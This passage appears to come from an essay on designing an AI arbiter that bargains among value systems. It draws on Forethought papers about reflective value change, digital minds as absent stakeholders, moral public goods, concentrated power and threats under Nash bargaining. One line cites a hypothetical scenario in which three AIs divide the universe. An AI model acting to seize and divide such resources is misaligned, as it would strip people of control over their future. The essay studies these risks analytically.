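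Arbital rejects simply predicting what people will think in a thousand years, partly because the AI would affect what they think. It would accept changes in values that come from learning facts, considering more arguments or understanding oneself better. This test would exclude the crudest manipulation, though rivals could still argue about which arguments people should hear.

They might also dislike the results. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) argues that people who reflect for a long time could reach very different views, even if they start with similar ones and make no factual mistakes. Many would reject the advice of a wiser version of themselves. To avoid both dangers, founders could have the arbiter use members' actual current values and update them only through the agreed revision procedure. They could also forbid the arbiter to try to change those values.

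### Is the parties' own concern enough?

Some would leave absent stakeholders out of the formula and rely on the parties who care about them. In Tomasik's compromise between ecologists and animal welfarists, the wild animals have no weight, but the welfarists bargain on their behalf for less suffering. Forethought thinks digital minds could benefit in this way too. Even if most people cared little about digital minds, a minority who cared more could bargain for better treatment of them, provided that the others had to give up little.

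Forethought expects trade between value systems to work best when they want different things. One group might turn the Milky Way into a comfortable society that most people today would recognize as good, while another fills the other galaxies with as much happiness as possible. Both would get nearly everything they wanted. Trade also works when a single use of resources satisfies both sides, such as a society whose members are blissful and wise. Trade helps much less when every side always wants more resources and can't combine its aims with the others'.

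A bargain can also lead parties with only modest concern for absent people to do more for them. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* suggests that parties could agree to fund goods they all value instead of each pursuing its own projects. Suppose a project costs 1 and brings C a benefit of 5, and A and B each value a benefit to C at 0.15 times the same benefit to themselves. The project is worth 0.75 to each, so neither will pay for it alone. If they split the cost, each pays 0.5 and gains 0.25 overall. An arbiter maximizing A and B's combined utilities would find such projects without anyone representing C.

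This only works if the parties care enough, and greater wealth may not make them more generous. Forethought estimates that billionaires own about $16 trillion. At a 5% return, they would earn $800 billion a year, and they give away about $50 billion, or 6% of that. Many past reforms happened because mistreated people protested, went on strike and organized, but chickens can't do this, and people could design digital minds that never complain.

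Concentrated power is a further problem, because a small group is less likely to include anyone with the right concerns. Suppose one person in a hundred would insist on protecting C, and the people who hold power are chosen at random. If 500 people hold power, the probability that at least one would insist is 99%. With ten people it is 10%, and with two it is 2%. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* warns that AI could concentrate power through coups, or by shifting income from workers to the owners of capital.

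An arbiter built by two superpowers would fit this description fairly well. Two governments may represent more views than two individuals do, particularly if voters can replace them, but outsiders would still depend heavily on who was in office. In the 2026 scenario where three AIs divide the universe, humans keep a quarter of space only because one of the AIs acts for some of them.

A party's concern for outsiders can put them in danger. Suppose A counts C's losses at a tenth of its own and B doesn't care about C. B could threaten to impose a loss of 1 on C if the talks fail. This would lower A's fallback from 0.48 to 0.38 and, under Nash's solution, raise B's share from 0.42 to 0.47. If the talks then failed and B carried out the threat, C would suffer only because A cared about C. Forethought warns that, on many moral views, such threats could destroy most of the future's value even if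 they used up only a small part of all resources. Agreeing to ignore threats when calculating the fallbacks would help here too, but A would have to keep to the agreement while C was in danger.
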